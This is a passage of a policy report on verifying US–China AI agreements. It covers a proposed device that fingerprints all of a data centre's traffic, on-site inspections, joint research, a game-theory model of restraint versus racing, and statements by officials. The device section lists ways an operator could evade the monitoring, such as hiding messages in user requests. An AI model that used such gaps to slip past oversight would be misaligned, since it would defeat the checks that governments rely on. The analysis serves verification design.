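Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews fairly soon, but how well these work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. The technical methods could give stronger evidence, but engineers have yet to build or properly test much of the equipment. Until they do, Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around it.

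Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, have designed a device that would let a foreign verifier check a data centre's work without reading its secrets. It would work like this:

1. Inspectors make sure that every data cable between the data centre and the outside world runs through the device.
2. The device cleans up each packet of data by evening out its timing and replacing fields in which the operator could hide a message.
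3. It then computes a hash of the packet's contents. A hash is a short code that works like a fingerprint: the same data always gives the same code, but nobody can work back from the code to the data.
4. The verifier receives only the hashes and notes when each one arrived. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of the same signal, so it can confirm that nothing else is leaving.
5. The operator stores the original data.
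6. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to send the matching data to a secure facility.
7. The facility checks the data against the hashes and reruns the declared computation to see whether it gives the same output. The verifier learns the result without seeing the data.

The verifier can check a random sample of records rather than all of them. If the operator has misreported a fraction *f* of its records and the verifier checks *k* records at random, the chance of catching at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)ᵏ. With 3,200 checks, the verifier has a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports one record in 1,000, however much data passes through. But if only one record in 10,000 is false, the verifier needs about 32,000 checks for the same chance.

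The design does not look for secret data centres. It also can't directly stop a forbidden computation inside the building. It only makes it hard to send the results out unnoticed, so guards would have to stop anyone from carrying them out by hand. An operator could still hide messages in the requests that come in from users. Rerunning a computation exactly is difficult because AI chips can give slightly different outputs for the same input. Even a perfect match would show only that the operator described its work honestly, and someone would still have to judge whether the agreement allowed that work.

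The device is so far only a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. In the meantime, governments could send inspectors to data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often replace technology that is not yet feasible. Seven of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) include on-site inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspection as usable now, but warns that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

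Inspectors can only visit buildings they know about. A secret project with thousands of chips would use a lot of electricity and might show up in satellite images, but inspectors would also want to know how many chips the country has. Smuggling makes China's chips harder to count, because nobody has a reliable record of the smuggled ones. Each government would also have to let the other's inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings, and neither has suggested it would.

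### Joint research and Track 2 talks

The two countries could start developing verification tools long before they agreed to use them. In a Cold War precedent from 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. Bucknall and colleagues credit this experiment with helping later arms control agreements.

They assess four areas in which rivals could cooperate on AI safety, and consider verification research and shared protocols easier than the other two.

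| Area | Main risks | A safer way to start |
|---|---|---|
| Verification research | Inspectors learn about sensitive hardware, or one side plants a flaw that lets it cheat | Develop the tools in the open and pay people to find flaws |
| Shared protocols | Each side promotes standards that suit its own industry | Agree on what counts as an AI incident |
| Shared infrastructure | A partner misuses shared computing power or inserts a hidden way in | Share general software for running tests |
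| Evaluations | Testers reveal how to draw out dangerous abilities | Study how to make tests reliable |

Verification research is relatively safe because confirming a claim about a model seldom makes the model more capable. It also benefits from joint work, since each government is more likely to trust a verification device that its own engineers helped design.

Track 2 (unofficial) talks are a natural place to begin. Western and Chinese academics at one such dialogue have already named verification as a possible area for cooperation. The Tsinghua-Brookings talks have produced three reports on AI terminology, which would help the two governments because they use words such as "control" differently. Dong Ting of Tsinghua proposes that the two governments take a few hours to consult each other about a suspicious video before either responds politically.

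Tsinghua's centre also does research for Chinese ministries, including the foreign and science ministries. This gives its ideas a route to officials, but it also means its scholars may not be fully independent of the government. People who join these talks probably favour cooperation already, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the two governments would accept.

### When restraint pays

Game theory can help show what verification would have to achieve. Suppose each government can either restrain its frontier AI development or race, and values the outcomes as follows. The numbers are only illustrative.

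| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 4 each | United States 0, China 3 |
| **United States races** | United States 3, China 0 | 2 each |

Both governments like joint restraint best, and the worst outcome for either is to restrain alone. Let *p* be the probability, in Washington's view, that China will restrain. Then:

- restraint is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
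- racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Restraint is worthwhile for Washington only if 4*p* is at least *p* + 2, which means that *p*, the chance that Beijing will also restrain itself, must be at least 2/3. The same calculation applies to Beijing. If each government thinks there is a 60% chance that the other will restrain itself, both will race, although both would prefer that neither did.

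Now suppose that verification exposes cheating early enough for the other country to resume its own work, which raises the value of restraining alone from 0 to 1. Restraint is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 1, and the threshold falls to 1/2. Two governments that each see a 60% chance of the other restraining would now restrain. Verification can therefore help even if it doesn't make them trust each other more.

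It helps much less if the winner of the race takes nearly everything. Suppose that racing alone is worth 5 and restraining alone is again worth 0. Racing then has an expected value of 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* expected from restraint at any probability. Even a government certain of the other's restraint would do better by cheating. Raising the value of restraining alone to 1 would not change this, because racing would still be worth one point more. Verification would have to reduce the cheater's reward to below 4, for example by triggering trade sanctions before the cheater could use its lead.

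If the two governments faced this choice repeatedly, they might cooperate even when racing alone was worth 5 points, because a cheater would gain one point once and could then lose two in every later round. But this works only if the first round does not permanently decide the contest.

Several leaders have described the stakes in ways that imply particular payoffs.

| Speaker | Statement | What it implies |
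|---|---|---|
| JD Vance, 2025 | If only the United States paused, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." | Restraining alone pays 0 or less |
| Scott Bessent, June 2026 | America's biggest AI risk is China getting ahead | Restraining alone is the worst outcome |
| Scott Bessent, September 2026 | "Nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race | Restraining alone pays far less than 0 |
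| Donald Trump, September 2026 | "Whoever wins with AI wins" | Racing alone pays 5 |
| Xi Jinping, September 2026 | The two countries can and should manage AI for good, under human control | Joint restraint pays 4 |

Cankaya and colleagues quote Vance, who also said he did not know whether the United States should pause. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) and *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting* (Gonzalez, 2026) report Bessent's remarks. ABC News reports Trump's and Xi's remarks.

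Bessent's September remark makes cooperation on a slowdown look especially hard. If restraining alone had a payoff of −6 for Washington, for example, Washington would need to be about 89% sure that China would restrain too. Trump's remark is worse for a slowdown, because no level of trust would be enough if he means it literally. Xi's words fit the more hopeful version of the game, but he has not offered to slow any Chinese developer, so his words are little evidence of what he would give up for joint restraint.

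Politicians also exaggerate, and what each country stands to gain or lose depends on the agreement. Bessent wants to beat China in AI and still sees a common interest in keeping hackers away from powerful models. These aims are consistent because a country gains no lead over its rival by letting criminals attack banks. Neither country has much to gain from secretly breaking a ban on biological weapons, either. The winner-takes-all problem mostly affects agreements to slow AI development and, to a lesser extent, agreements to limit military AI.

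### Sceptics and optimists

Some sceptics suspect that Beijing would use talks to gain time or better chips. Singer, who supports talks, offers some evidence for this when he writes that the Chinese delegation came to Geneva in 2024 wanting Washington to lift its export controls. But talks can delay a country only if it stops doing something while they continue. The exchange MacCarthy and Schonander propose would not require either side to pause anything, and Washington tightened its chip controls three days before the Shenzhen summit.

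The sceptics' objection to promises that nobody can check is stronger. Senator Richard Blumenthal told Semafor that he saw no path to an agreement because the two countries were "more competing than cooperating". He is probably right about agreements on a slowdown or autonomous weapons, where cheating would be valuable and hard to detect. The objection matters less for exchanging testing methods, because a country that received nothing useful could stop sharing its own.

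The record of earlier talks is also weak. The Geneva talks had no second round, and the ministers' meetings set up under the 2015 cybercrime agreement lapsed within a few years. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries have an interest in avoiding a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together". Optimists reply that conditions have changed since 2024, because Chinese laboratories now test for extreme risks and both governments have seen what a model like Mythos can do. This is a good reason to try again with a narrow agenda, but not to expect the two countries to limit their own AI development.

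Optimists disagree about what would make cooperation work. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (2026) bases its optimism on American leverage. ORF Middle East's *Chips without architecture* counters that cooperation based on an American lead will change whenever the lead does. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a runner-up in an annual essay contest, builds on the nuclear statement and argues that AI cooperation can succeed where trade cooperation could not.

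The optimists' best evidence is that enemies have helped each other with safety before. In the early 1960s, as Bucknall and colleagues recount, the United States shared basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations with the Soviet Union. The Americans gained because an accidental Soviet explosion could have started a war. They could also explain the early locks without revealing how their weapons worked. Some AI safety techniques, such as a method for keeping agents inside a test environment, may be similar.

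Baker and colleagues add that a shock can quickly lead rivals to cooperate, as the Cuban missile crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 did. An AI disaster or near miss might likewise persuade governments to accept inspections they would refuse today. But planning to cooperate only after a disaster is risky, because the first one might be too large to recover from. Verification equipment also takes years to develop, so if the two countries want to be able to carry out inspections after a shock, their engineers need to start on it now.

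Even a shock might not be enough to produce an agreement. The Townhall column recounts an exchange in which its writer told a counterpart in Beijing that the United States and the Soviet Union had needed more than a decade after the Cuban missile crisis to build towards nuclear coordination. The counterpart answered, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." Chinese officials who share that view may think the weaker side comes to regret arms control, and may prefer to catch up before accepting any limits.
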